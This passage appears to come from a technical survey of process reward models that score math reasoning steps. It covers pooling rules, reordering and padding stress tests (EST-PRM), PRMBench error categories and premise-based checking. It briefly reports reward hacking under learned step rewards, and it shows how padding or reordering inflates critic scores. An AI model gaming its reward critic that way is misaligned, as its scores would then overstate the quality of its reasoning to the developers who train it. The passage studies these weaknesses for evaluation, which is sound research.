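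A single test can also create a gap between averages. On the 72B model's solutions, taking the product of RLHFlow-Deepseek's step scores beats using only the last score by 1.8 points on average, but that gap comes entirely from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. On the other six tests, the product averages 66.7 and the last score averages 66.8.

The argument against multiplying forecasts is sound, but multiplying them often seems to do little harm in practice. Best-of-N selection depends only on how the candidates rank, and if they are similar in length, counting a risk several times may lower all their scores by similar amounts. The choice of rule also matters less than the quality of the critic. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2 percent with the 7B model and 70.2 percent with the 72B model. Of the critics in the table, only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B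 beat the first figure, and none beat the second.

In an earlier comparison of seven pooling rules, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that using the last step's score worked poorly with human labels but much better with Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. In general, the minimum worked well for best-of-N selection and the product for weighted voting, which adds up the chain scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

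Later results fit this pattern only in part. VersaPRM uses judge labels, and the minimum was its best rule overall, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. *SPARE* also labels steps by evaluating them, but it found that the last score worked best and that the product and minimum sometimes did worse than an outcome critic. For uPRM, the last score beat the product by 1 point on one model's solutions and by 0.1 on another's, and the two rules tied on a third's. A developer cannot safely infer the best rule from the label source alone.

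Zhang and colleagues also found that critics can depend heavily on the answer even when they score every step. For Math-Shepherd, Skywork-7B and both versions of EurusPRM, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. In those cases the minimum equals the last score, so lowering an earlier score changes the minimum only if the earlier score falls below the last one.

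This matters for order because a scrambled solution can still end with the right answer. On solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning, Math-Shepherd located the first error 13.9 percent of the time, averaged over four datasets, compared with 38.2 percent for the Qwen model trained on PRM800K and 53.9 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. These were ordinary reasoning errors, not scrambled steps, but a critic that misses most of them seems unlikely to reliably catch a misplaced step.

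### What happens when a step disappears

Moving a step leaves the number of scores unchanged, but deleting one removes a factor from the product. Zheng gives the example of a chain with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. If the other scores stay the same, deleting the 0.7 step raises the product by 43 percent, from 0.454 to 0.648, even if the step is necessary to the argument. The geometric mean rises by only 5 percent. A critic that reads the prefix can offset this increase by giving lower scores to later steps that relied on the missing one.

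To measure the combined effect, Zheng took 32 solutions to each problem, deleted a necessary step from one, had the critic score the shortened version, and replaced another candidate with it. Zheng then checked whether the pooling rule selected a different solution. The selection changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean for all seven critics on both sets of mathematics problems. The gap averaged 9.6 percentage points, but it ranged from 0.7 to 26.7 and was not statistically significant for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

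A second experiment gives some evidence that PRM scores reflect dependencies between steps. Zheng compared deleting necessary steps with deleting redundant ones, such as restatements. Deleting a necessary step raised the product less often in every case. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the difference was 33.5 percentage points on GSM8K and 14.5 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The necessary and redundant steps came from different questions, so other differences between them may have contributed.

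If a step comes after one that depends on it, this creates the same gap as deleting it, at least until the step appears. These critics may therefore be somewhat sensitive to broken order, although the experiment did not test reordered steps.

Accuracy is a poor test of whether the rule for combining step scores affects which reasoning a critic prefers, because the critic can choose different solutions and still get the same number of answers right. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B selected 447 correct answers out of 500 with both the product and the geometric mean, but the two rules selected different solutions to 121 of the questions.

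### Step scores against a single score

An outcome critic has no step scores to combine. Lee and colleagues compared outcome and step-level critics, testing a classifier version of each and a written version, which writes out its judgement. In mathematics, the step-level classifier did better than the outcome classifier, as earlier work had found. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects including law, history and biology, the two classifiers did about equally well. The written step-level critic did worse than both, and the written outcome critic did best overall.

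One reason is that PRM training usually treats every step after an error as wrong, even though later steps correct the error in some solutions. In ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which humans marked the first error, 15.3 percent of the solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The step-level critics were particularly inaccurate on these solutions.

Length also causes errors, because each additional step gives the critic another chance to misjudge a sound solution. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* proves that, under certain assumptions about how step errors vary and correlate, a step-level critic's expected squared error on a log scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. An outcome critic's error stays below a fixed limit. In the experiments, too, the written outcome critic's gain over majority voting tended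 to be larger in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of 0.399), while the written step-level critic's gain tended to be smaller (−0.608). The written step-level critic was also at a disadvantage because its training data excluded written judgements that disagreed with the step labels, which removed many long solutions.

In one of the paper's tests, outcome critics performed worse when, according to the text, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The drop shows that the critics use the content of the intermediate steps and do more than recognise a memorised answer. A caption describes the steps as "randomly shuffled", but the test does not show how the critics would perform with the original steps in a different order.

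### Step scores in training

Little is public about whether developers train the leading models of 2026 with PRMs. The clearest statement from a major developer dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in the report on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek said that steps were hard to define and judge, and that a learned step reward led to reward hacking. For mathematics and programming, it instead relied on automatic checks of the final result. In the same month, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the best ways to use PRMs in reinforcement learning were still unexplored.

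The published experiments mostly involve smaller models. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by checking its answers to easier problems, and it solved 32.2 percent of MATH-500. When they added a PRM's scores and harder problems without answers, it solved 34.0 percent. Although the comparison changes two things at once, it shows that step scores could be most useful on problems whose answers the developer does not have. The way step scores are combined matters in training too. In medical question answering, *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) found that training on the mean step score pushed the reward close to 1 while accuracy fell 0.9 points below the untrained model's. Accuracy stayed above the untrained model's when training used the minimum step score.

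Critics that write out a judgement now compete with classifiers, but they are slower. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* measured about 0.03 seconds per solution for its step-level critic that writes out judgements and 0.06 for its outcome critic that does the same, against 0.0005 for the classifiers. The paper did not test newer critics of this kind, such as R-PRM, because their developers designed them mainly for mathematics.

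A critic that writes out its judgement can check whether a step uses a result that has not yet appeared, but its training has to reward that check. StepWiser, for example, reasons in words about each chunk of a solution before scoring it. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), its training labels depend on how much a chunk changes the success rate of sampled continuations. If the school's bill began with the correct total, that line would probably raise the success rate almost to 1, so the pens and books steps could add very little. The misplaced step would then get most of the credit.

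## EST-PRM: reordering steps without breaking the argument

In a test called EST-PRM, Shihab and colleagues reordered the steps of solutions in ways meant to keep the argument intact, then measured how the scores of five PRMs changed. Reordering weakened the correlation between score and correctness for four of the five, and Math-Shepherd lost about 40 percent of its correlation. Because the test uses reorderings meant to be harmless, it can detect a critic that reacts to them but not one that ignores a harmful change.

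### How the test works

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, with 400 from MATH-500, 400 from GSM8K and 200 from PRMBench, a benchmark for detecting faulty steps. Shihab and colleagues then had the same model corrupt half of the solutions by inserting an error near the middle of a correct solution and carrying it through to a wrong answer. They reviewed 200 corrupted solutions by hand and found that 98 percent kept the style of the original, so a critic could not easily spot them by their wording. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained.

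The test changes the chains in three ways: it pads them with restatements such as "Let me restate what we have so far", adds confidence markers such as "clearly" or "by definition" before each step, and reorders the steps. None of these should make a correct chain wrong or a wrong chain correct, so a good critic's scores should hardly change.

To reorder the steps, a program tracks which step defines each variable and which steps use it, and keeps each definition before its uses. Within that limit, it either reverses the steps or moves the highest-scoring movable step as early or as late as possible. The paper's example has the same structure as the school's bill, with two separate calculations followed by their sum. Two of the three strategies use the critic's own scores to choose which step to move, so the test searches for weak spots rather than sampling typical reorderings.

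Shihab and colleagues report two measures. The first, correlation collapse, is the fall in the Pearson correlation ρ between chain scores and correctness:

Δρ = ρ(scores before, correctness) − ρ(scores after, correctness)

The second measure, the score-inflation rate, is the share of chains whose score rises by more than 10 percent of its original value. A critic can fail on one measure and pass on the other. If every score rose by 0.1, every chain that started below 1 would count as inflated, but the correlation would not change. The inflation rate also depends on where scores start. On a scale that ends at 1, a score of 0.95 cannot rise by 10 percent, while a score of 0.10 counts as inflated once it passes 0.11.

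### What reordering did to the scores

The last critic in the table is a control, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This small general-purpose model is prompted to output 1.0 if every step is correct and 0.0 otherwise. The paper gives no inflation rate for it.

| Critic | Correlation before | Fall after reordering | Correlation after | Scores inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.152 | 0.229 | 32.8% |
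| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.115 | 0.297 | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.049 | 0.346 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.035 | 0.399 | 21.5% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.014 | 0.114 | 1.4% |
| Llama critic | 0.340 | 0.014 | 0.326 | Not reported |

Math-Shepherd and Skywork tracked correctness better than the Llama critic before reordering, but worse than it afterwards. The Llama critic may be steadier partly because its output is all-or-nothing and stays the same unless its verdict changes.

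RLHFlow's result is weak evidence about robustness because its scores barely correlated with correctness before reordering. The correlation was 0.100, so the scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variance in correctness. Even if reordering had removed that correlation completely, the drop would have been smaller than Skywork's. The low starting correlation is puzzling, because an RLHFlow critic chose answers about as well as Math-Shepherd in the Qwen team's best-of-eight comparison. The way EST-PRM ran the model or pooled its scores may be partly responsible.

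Shihab and colleagues explain the falls as noise. Suppose reordering adds a random amount to each score, unrelated to both the original score and correctness. The covariance between score and correctness then stays the same while the scores spread out, which lowers the correlation:

ρ(after) = ρ(before) × σ / √(σ² + ν²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the original scores and ν is the standard deviation of the noise. For the noise to lower Math-Shepherd from 0.381 to 0.229, ν would have to be about 1.3 times σ.

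However, the paper's plot of Math-Shepherd's scores does not fit this explanation. After reordering, the scores of corrupted chains rise, while those of correct chains mostly stay the same. This change depends on correctness, which violates the theorem's assumption. Reordering seems to have made faulty chains look better, which is worse than adding noise.

The pooling rule may account for some of this. EST-PRM averages the step scores of every PRM, although Math-Shepherd's developers use the minimum. Math-Shepherd's scores are forecasts of success, so they should drop at an error and stay low. Suppose the books step of the school's bill contains the error 2 × 5 = 12, which makes the total 24. Suppose also that a critic gives 0.9 to each step before the error and 0.2 to every step from the error onward. The scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 if the pens come first, with a mean of 0.433, but all three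 are 0.2 if the books come first, which lowers the mean to 0.2.

Both orders are allowed and every step score is reasonable, but moving the pens step to the front more than doubles the chain score. The minimum and the last score are 0.2 in both orders, and a correct chain would score 0.9 in both. Averaging can therefore raise the scores of faulty chains without changing those of correct ones, even when the critic makes no mistakes. Repeating the test with the minimum instead of the average would show how much of Math-Shepherd's fall comes from averaging.

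Some of the sensitivity to order probably comes from the language models that developers turn into PRMs. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that reordering the facts in a problem, without changing the task, could lower accuracy by more than 30 percent. Models did best when the facts came in the order the solution used them. A critic that inherits this sensitivity would judge some valid step orders less reliably than others.

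### Reorderings that broke the argument

Three annotators checked 500 of the changed chains without knowing the type of change or the PRMs' scores. They judged 11.3 percent of the reorderings invalid, compared with 3.6 percent of the padded chains and 1.1 percent of those with confidence markers. Shihab and colleagues attribute most of the invalid cases to failures in complex dependency graphs.

Tracking variables can also miss dependencies in solutions written in plain language. The line "12 + 10 = 22" uses the results of two earlier steps but contains no variable. A program that looks only for variables could let the total move to the front of the school's bill.

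The final evaluation set probably still contains at least 250 invalid reorderings, roughly 5 percent of the set, although the paper reports that filtering removed the invalid chains. The annotators saw only a sample. If 11.3 percent of all 5,000 reorderings were invalid, there would be about 565 invalid chains, and filtering removed only 313 chains for any reason.

On those chains, a critic that notices the broken argument and lowers its score loses correlation, because the final answer is still right and the chain still counts as correct. This might exaggerate the drops in correlation, but it is unlikely to explain why Math-Shepherd lost four times as much as Qwen. Math-Shepherd would have to be much better than Qwen at noticing broken arguments, but on ProcessBench it was much worse at locating errors in solutions with correct answers. The problem affects the inflation rates less, since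 a critic that marks down a broken chain does not inflate its score.

### Why padding can raise a mean

Padding does not change the order of the original steps, but it exposes a weakness in the mean that Shihab and colleagues set out as a theorem. Take a chain of k steps with an average score of r, and insert m restatements with an average score of q. The original scores add up to kr and the new ones to mq, so the new mean is:

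(kr + mq) / (k + m)

Subtracting r gives the change:

(kr + mq) / (k + m) − r = [m / (k + m)] × (q − r)

The score rises exactly when the restatements score higher on average than the original steps. For example, if four steps average 0.7 and four restatements score 0.95, the mean is (2.8 + 3.8) / 8 = 0.825. This is 18 percent higher than the original score, enough to count as inflated, even though the restatements add nothing to the argument. Adding more restatements moves the mean closer to 0.95.

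The proof assumes that the original steps keep their scores. This assumption holds if the restatements all come at the end. If any come earlier, a PRM that reads the prefix may score the steps after them differently.

Padding inflated 47.6 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores and 38.8 percent of DeepSeek-Math-PRM's, and lowered their correlations by 0.089 and 0.093. Math-Shepherd gave restatements slightly lower scores than other steps, so its average chain score fell by 0.027, as the theorem predicts, but its correlation also fell, by 0.128. Confidence markers had much less effect, and no critic's correlation fell by more than 0.020.

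Qwen's figure is for the critic combined with a rule that its developers do not use. They multiply the step scores, so padding cannot raise the result, because each added score is at most 1. In the example above, if each original step scores 0.7, padding lowers the product from 0.240 to 0.196 and leaves the minimum at 0.7. The last score can rise, however, because it is now the score of the restatement at the end.

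### Three attempts at a defence

Shihab and colleagues tried three ways of flagging changed chains on Math-Shepherd. The table shows the share of changed chains each method caught. The last column, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random changed chain as more suspicious than a random unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Defence | Padded chains caught | Reordered chains caught | AUROC |
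|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with a language-model critic | 19% | 34% | 0.72 |
| Length penalty | 13% | 22% | 0.63 |
| Conformal abstention | 0% | 0% | 0.53 |

The ensemble takes the lower of the PRM's score and the critic's score for the changed chain, and flags the chain if that score is still more than 10 percent above the PRM's score for the original. Its false-alarm rate was 5 to 6 percent. It can only flag chains whose PRM score rose by more than 10 percent, so it cannot catch the reordered chains whose scores did not inflate, about two thirds of the total in the main test.

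The length penalty subtracts 0.02 per step before a similar comparison. Reordering does not change the number of steps, so the penalty does not address it.

Conformal abstention compares a chain's score with the scores of 1,000 unchanged chains and abstains when the score is unusually low. Shihab and colleagues say it failed because the changed chains' scores stayed within the normal range. The formula also could not catch a chain whose score had gone up.

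The ensemble and the length penalty also need the original chain for comparison. A developer training a policy has only the chain the policy wrote, with no unpadded or unshuffled version. The two methods can help diagnose a critic in experiments, but as they stand they could not protect a training run.

### Why an order-blind critic would pass

The 13 ROSCOE metrics whose scores cannot change with step order would get a perfect result for reordering, with no loss of correlation and no inflated scores. A small fall in the table could therefore mean that a critic can identify equivalent orders, or that it is largely insensitive to order. Qwen's fall of 0.035 fits either explanation.

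Scrambling the steps without regard to dependencies would help to tell these apart. Shihab and colleagues list unconstrained random reordering as one of two controls, but they report no result for it in the main text or appendices. The other control, neutral filler text, lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012.

Even if EST-PRM had a result for random reordering, correlation collapse would be the wrong measure. EST-PRM judges correctness by the final answer, which a scrambled chain still contains, and Chen and colleagues found that models can usually extract the right answer from shuffled lines. If a critic rightly gave scrambled arguments low scores, its scores would appear to no longer track correctness. A useful test of broken order has to label the argument itself rather than its final answer.

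### Shuffle tests in research on coherence

Research on text coherence has used shuffling for much longer. The best-known example is Barzilay and Lapata's *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008). They shuffled the sentences of newspaper articles about earthquakes and official reports of aviation accidents, producing up to 20 random orders of each text, and measured how often a model ranked the original above a shuffled version. Their model tracked how people, places and things recur from sentence to sentence. It ranked the original higher 87.2 percent of the time for earthquakes and 90.4 percent for accidents, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

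The test assumes that the original order is coherent, but makes no assumption about how coherent each permutation is. Barzilay and Lapata therefore compared permutations only with the original.

Experiments with human readers support this caution. In *Inferring Strategies for Sentence Ordering in Multidocument News Summarization* (2011), ten people each arranged ten sets of news sentences into readable texts. Almost all of the 100 results were different, and the researchers considered them all acceptable. Yet when 50 people arranged the same eight sentences, they produced only 21 of the 40,320 possible orders. More people would probably have found a few other orders, but a random shuffle of eight sentences is very likely to be bad. A shuffle test can therefore have mostly accurate labels without checking whether a model accepts a good alternative order.

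Shuffled text is also unlike what people write when they organise a text poorly, as *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018) points out. A model can learn to recognise shuffles very well without learning much about coherence. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues reached 97.8 percent accuracy by training a standard language model on shuffled newspaper articles for less than ten minutes. They argued that the model had probably learned to detect signs of shuffling, and that a fair test should exclude any model trained on shuffled text.

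They also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences, which leaves more of the original transitions in place. As the blocks grew from one sentence to five, the average accuracy of a model with no such training fell from 94.5 to 77.9 percent. On stories from Reddit, its accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, close to chance. People's accuracy on newspaper articles stayed at about 95 percent throughout.

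*Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2021) tested whether success on shuffled text carries over to real text. It gave five coherence models pairs of translations, one human and one machine, and counted how often each model preferred the human one. Annotators had confirmed on a sample that the human translations were more coherent. The two models that scored above 90 percent on shuffled articles chose the human translation only 48.7 and 43.4 percent of the time, which is below chance. The best model's accuracy also dropped from 93.2 percent on full shuffles to 67.3 percent when only three neighbouring sentences had changed places.

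### A two-sided test

A better test for reasoning critics would include both allowed and breaking reorderings of the same correct chains. This requires a reliable record of which steps depend on which. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues (2025) built a dependency record by prompting GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list the premises and earlier steps that each step uses. Topological sorting then generates the allowed orders by repeatedly choosing any step whose prerequisites have already appeared, until no steps are left. It can correctly place a line like "12 + 10 = 22" if the lists are right, so people would still need to check a sample of them.

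When He and colleagues added the reordered solutions to the training data for models that solve logic problems, average accuracy rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points. The same graph can be used to create test cases whose order breaks the argument, by placing a step before one of its prerequisites.

The two kinds of reordering should be equally far from the original, or a critic could pass by marking down whichever looks less familiar. In the school's bill, the swap of pens and books and the swap of books and total are a suitable pair. The test would count how often the critic scores the allowed version higher, with a tie counting as half. An order-blind critic would get 50 percent, and so would one that penalised every departure from the original order equally.

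Testing a critic on one chain is not enough, as the later-weighted mean from the pens-and-books table shows. Starting from pens, books, total, it gives 0.908 to the allowed swap and 0.867 to the breaking one, which is the correct ranking. Starting from books, pens, total, it gives 0.892 to the allowed swap and 0.900 to the breaking one, which is the wrong ranking. Over the two starting orders, it does no better than chance.

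This comparison should be reported with a measure of how much allowed reorderings change the score, because a critic could rank every pair correctly and still score those reorderings inconsistently. The test should also use the pooling rule that the critic's developers recommend, so that an artefact of averaging is not mistaken for a fault in the critic. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) suggests a further control, since one of its tests reorders every sentence except the last and measures only the language model's response to that last sentence. The same method would show whether a critic's score for the final step depends on the order of the steps before it.

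Laban and colleagues' warning about training on shuffled text applies here too. If developers use scrambled chains in training, as *CRoS* does to calculate a reward, a test built from similar scrambles no longer gives independent evidence. It would help to also test on chains that models wrote in a poor order without being prompted to. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) suggests these may be common among models that reason about images. It reports that 44 percent of the steps GPT-5-mini shared with the benchmark's reference solutions were out of sequence. Some of those steps may just be in a different valid order, so someone would first have to check them against a dependency graph.

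## PRMBench and premise links: errors that lie between steps

A chain can have its steps in a sensible order and still contain errors that nobody could find by reading one step at a time. To catch these errors, a critic has to track how the steps depend on one another, which it also has to do to notice when steps are out of order. The table gives five examples based on the school's bill, where the pens cost 12 and the books cost 10.

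| Error | Example | Why a single step does not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Suppose the total is 22. Then the pens cost 22 − 10 = 12, so the total is 12 + 10 = 22. | The 12 comes from the total it is meant to prove. |
| Missing prerequisite | The pens cost 12. The total is 12 + 10 = 22. | No step works out the 10. |
| Contradiction | The pens cost 12. Since the pens cost 14, the total is 14 + 10 = 24. | The addition is right but uses the wrong price. |
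| Redundancy | The pens cost 12. Four pens at 3 each come to 12. | The second line is true but adds nothing. |
| Inherited error | The books cost 2 × 5 = 12. The total is 12 + 12 = 24. | The total follows correctly from a false result. |

Of these errors, a missing prerequisite is the most like an ordering fault, because a step that comes too late leaves the same gap as one that is absent. In published tests, PRMs catch contradictions about as often as plainly false statements, but they fail to catch most circular reasoning and missing prerequisites.

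### How PRMBench alters correct solutions

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* from correct solutions in PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset from Lightman and colleagues. They prompted GPT-4o to introduce a particular type of error into each solution by changing the question, changing steps or adding new ones. GPT-4o also listed the steps that were now wrong and explained why. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases, with an average of 13.4 steps per case, of which 2.1 are wrong. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved more than 92 percent of the alterations.

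Four of the nine categories mainly concern relations between steps: redundancy, circular logic, contradictions and missing prerequisites. Three mainly concern statements that are false in themselves: claims that contradict established facts, rules used in a domain where they do not apply, and highly confident false claims. The "deception" category contains subtly altered statements that look correct. The last category contains only correct solutions, to test whether a critic accepts different routes to the same answer.

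The paper's own examples show that the division is rough. In the circular example, the problem is to find x³ − 2x + 1 given that x² − x − 1 = 0. The altered solution assumes the answer is 2, substitutes it into the equation and declares the assumption verified. The algebra is fine, so a critic has to notice that the 2 was assumed. But the example of a missing prerequisite changes the question to (√(x − 3))² = 5, and its first step treats this as |x − 3| = 5, ignoring that x cannot be less than 3. A critic could catch that from the question and one step. The contradiction example is even easier to catch because the altered step begins with the word "Incorrectly".

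### Blindness to dependencies or a bias towards acceptance

To score a critic, Song and colleagues turn each step score into a verdict of correct or wrong. They then calculate F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, once for correct steps and once for wrong ones. Their formula gives each F1 a weight, but the published figures match a plain average:

PRMScore = (F1 for correct steps + F1 for wrong steps) / 2

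About 84 percent of the steps are correct, so a critic that accepted everything would get 91.5 for correct steps, 0 for wrong ones and a PRMScore of about 46. Math-Shepherd gets 47.0, even though it rejects nearly half of the correct steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has the best score of any open PRM, 68.2, while three human volunteers got 83.8 on a sample of 450 cases.

The combined score does not show whether a critic overlooks dependencies or just accepts most steps. A critic that accepted steps regardless of their content would reject wrong and correct steps equally often, so each cell below gives the percentage of wrong steps a critic rejects, followed by the percentage of correct steps it rejects in the same category.

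| Category | Math-Shepherd | RLHFlow-DeepSeek | ReasonEval-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 43.7 / 44.4 | 1.2 / 3.9 | 25.1 / 6.0 | 3.5 / 2.0 | 70.4 / 33.5 |
| Circular logic | 58.6 / 50.1 | 9.8 / 6.4 | 13.6 / 10.2 | 16.3 / 3.9 | 66.2 / 34.6 |
| Missing prerequisite | 54.5 / 48.2 | 7.1 / 5.6 | 15.4 / 4.6 | 18.1 / 4.4 | 34.7 / 11.2 |
| Contradiction | 68.6 / 50.1 | 13.4 / 4.8 | 29.4 / 3.4 | 37.6 / 5.6 | 74.3 / 15.7 |
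| False claim | 68.0 / 51.1 | 16.2 / 5.4 | 23.7 / 3.4 | 43.3 / 5.2 | 55.4 / 11.2 |
| Rule from the wrong domain | 60.5 / 55.4 | 12.2 / 6.3 | 23.8 / 4.6 | 39.1 / 7.8 | 80.4 / 18.7 |
| Confident false claim | 75.1 / 48.3 | 33.5 / 5.1 | 29.0 / 3.1 | 60.5 / 4.8 | 56.5 / 9.6 |

Three of the four PRMs, RLHFlow-DeepSeek, ReasonEval and Qwen's critic, are clearly biased towards acceptance. They accept about 90 percent or more of the correct steps in every category and miss most of the wrong ones in nearly every category. But this bias cannot explain why Qwen's critic catches 60.5 percent of confident false claims and only 16.3 percent of circular steps, since it accepts correct steps at almost the same rate in both categories. Math-Shepherd is biased towards rejection, but it also barely distinguishes circular steps or steps with missing prerequisites from sound ones. Besides being biased, these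 critics seem partly unable to detect dependencies between steps.

The critics do take some account of earlier steps, since they do about as well on contradictions as on false claims. A contradiction gives the critic two statements that clash, but to spot a missing prerequisite it has to notice that something is absent, which seems harder. A misplaced total lacks support but contradicts nothing, so the prerequisite results are probably a better guide than the contradiction results to how a PRM would treat a broken order. However, each critic's verdicts depend on a single threshold, so a critic might still score unsupported steps slightly lower than sound ones without changing its verdicts.

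The low rates for redundancy are less of a failure, since a PRM trained to judge correctness should accept a true but unnecessary step. Song and colleagues suggest using fewer "neutral" steps in training, because human labellers often gave redundant steps that label.

GPT-4o separates wrong steps from correct ones better than these PRMs in all four between-step categories, but it wrote the alterations and may recognise its own edits. The human volunteers averaged 82.1 on the between-step categories and 84.1 on the three categories of false statements, so between-step errors were only slightly harder for people.

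Testing PRMs on how well they choose between finished answers might not reveal these weaknesses. Across seven PRMs and two sets of mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found almost no relation between PRMScore and accuracy in choosing the best of eight solutions (Somers' D of −0.05). With thirteen PRMs and four sets, the correlation was 0.28, but the PRMs' average accuracies all fell between 82.6 and 84.4 percent.

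### Newer results on PRMBench

*SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) retests several PRMs and introduces a critic of the same name. The critic learns from final answers alone. A small model learns to predict whether a solution will succeed, and a formula from game theory then divides that prediction among the steps to produce training labels. OVM, a comparison critic built on the same base model, gives every step in a solution the label of its final answer. The table shows PRMScores, and its last column gives the average score for the three categories of false statements.

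| Critic | Redundancy | Circular logic | Missing prerequisite | Contradiction | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 42.3 | 47.3 | 43.1 | 42.3 | 46.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek | 46.4 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 49.2 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | 48.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 59.4 | 63.1 |
| OVM | 50.0 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 48.7 | 46.4 |
| SPRM | 52.5 | 64.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 63.7 |

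Most of the older critics show the same pattern as in the original results. SPRM does much better on circular logic, scoring 21.5 points above OVM, which suggests that how a developer assigns credit to steps affects whether the critic detects circularity. But the paper reports only combined scores for these categories, so part of the gain could come from a better balance between accepting and rejecting steps. Small differences also mean little here, because ReasonEval-7B scored 61.0 for redundancy in the original paper and 49.2 in this one.

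Training on problems with explicit preconditions also helps. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) generated about a million steps from planning problems, in which some actions are possible only after others, such as unlocking a door after getting the key. A program checks each action against the current state and gives impossible actions a reward of 0. On PRMBench, further training on this data raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's F1 for wrong steps from 39.4 to 44.2 and lowered its F1 for correct steps from 91.5 to 90.9.

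The effect was much larger on planning itself. On a type of planning problem that Pisano and Navigli kept out of training, the original Qwen critic accepted every sound chain but found the first error in only 9.5 percent of the faulty ones. After the extra training, it found 83.1 percent and still accepted 98.9 percent of the sound chains. A PRM can therefore learn to check preconditions, at least when the steps follow fixed templates, as they do in this dataset.

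### Checking a step against its premises

Another approach is to work out what each step relies on before judging it. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. For the school's total, these are the pens step and the books step. The method needs no special training and has four stages:

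1. A language model reads the question and the earlier steps, and lists the premises of the current step.
2. The model checks the step by itself for mathematical errors.
3. The model checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, without seeing unrelated steps.
4. A program follows the premise links. If a step passed both checks but relies on a faulty step, the program marks it as an "accumulation error", meaning that it inherits an earlier mistake.

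Suppose the books step gives 2 × 5 = 12 and the total step gives 12 + 12 = 24. The books step fails the mathematical check. The total step passes both checks, but the program marks it as inheriting the error because it relies on the books step. The pens step remains correct.

If the links are right, this method should give consistent results when steps are reordered so that each step still follows its premises. Swapping the pens and books steps, for example, does not change the premises of any step. If the total comes first, however, there are no earlier steps to list as its premises. The method should then reject the total as unsupported, but a model that checks only for consistency might accept it, as ReCEval's check against earlier conclusions does.

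To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to math problems from GSM8K, MATH, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. The researchers sampled solutions with right and wrong answers, and had GPT-4o insert errors into some of the correct ones and carry those errors through the later steps. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview supplied the reference premises and error labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premises in four and the error labels in five.

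In the baseline, the model receives the question and all the steps so far, and directly labels the current step as correct, wrong or inheriting an error. The table shows the percentage of steps labelled correctly with this full context, then with premises the model extracted itself.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 → 64.5 | 60.2 → 54.9 | 55.1 → 59.2 | 59.5 → 61.8 |
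| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 → 81.9 | 69.8 → 75.5 | 63.5 → 72.5 | 69.5 → 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 → 80.6 | 67.5 → 77.3 | 62.5 → 74.4 | 62.2 → 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 76.5 | 68.6 → 73.0 | 69.4 → 79.4 |

The paper tests three more models, and accuracy rises in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on MATH.

The largest gains are on inherited errors. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12 percent of inherited errors when given the full context and 57.5 percent when given the premises. Its accuracy on steps with their own errors rose from 60.9 to 75.3 percent. Its accuracy on correct steps fell from 96.8 to 88.8 percent, so some of the improvement came from a greater tendency to reject steps, whether or not they were correct.

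Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gain to the shorter context, which removes distractions. But their method also splits one question into separate checks and uses a program to find inherited errors, while the baseline asks the model to identify those errors. A fairer comparison would have the model check each step with the full context, then run the same program on its verdicts. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from hiding unrelated steps.

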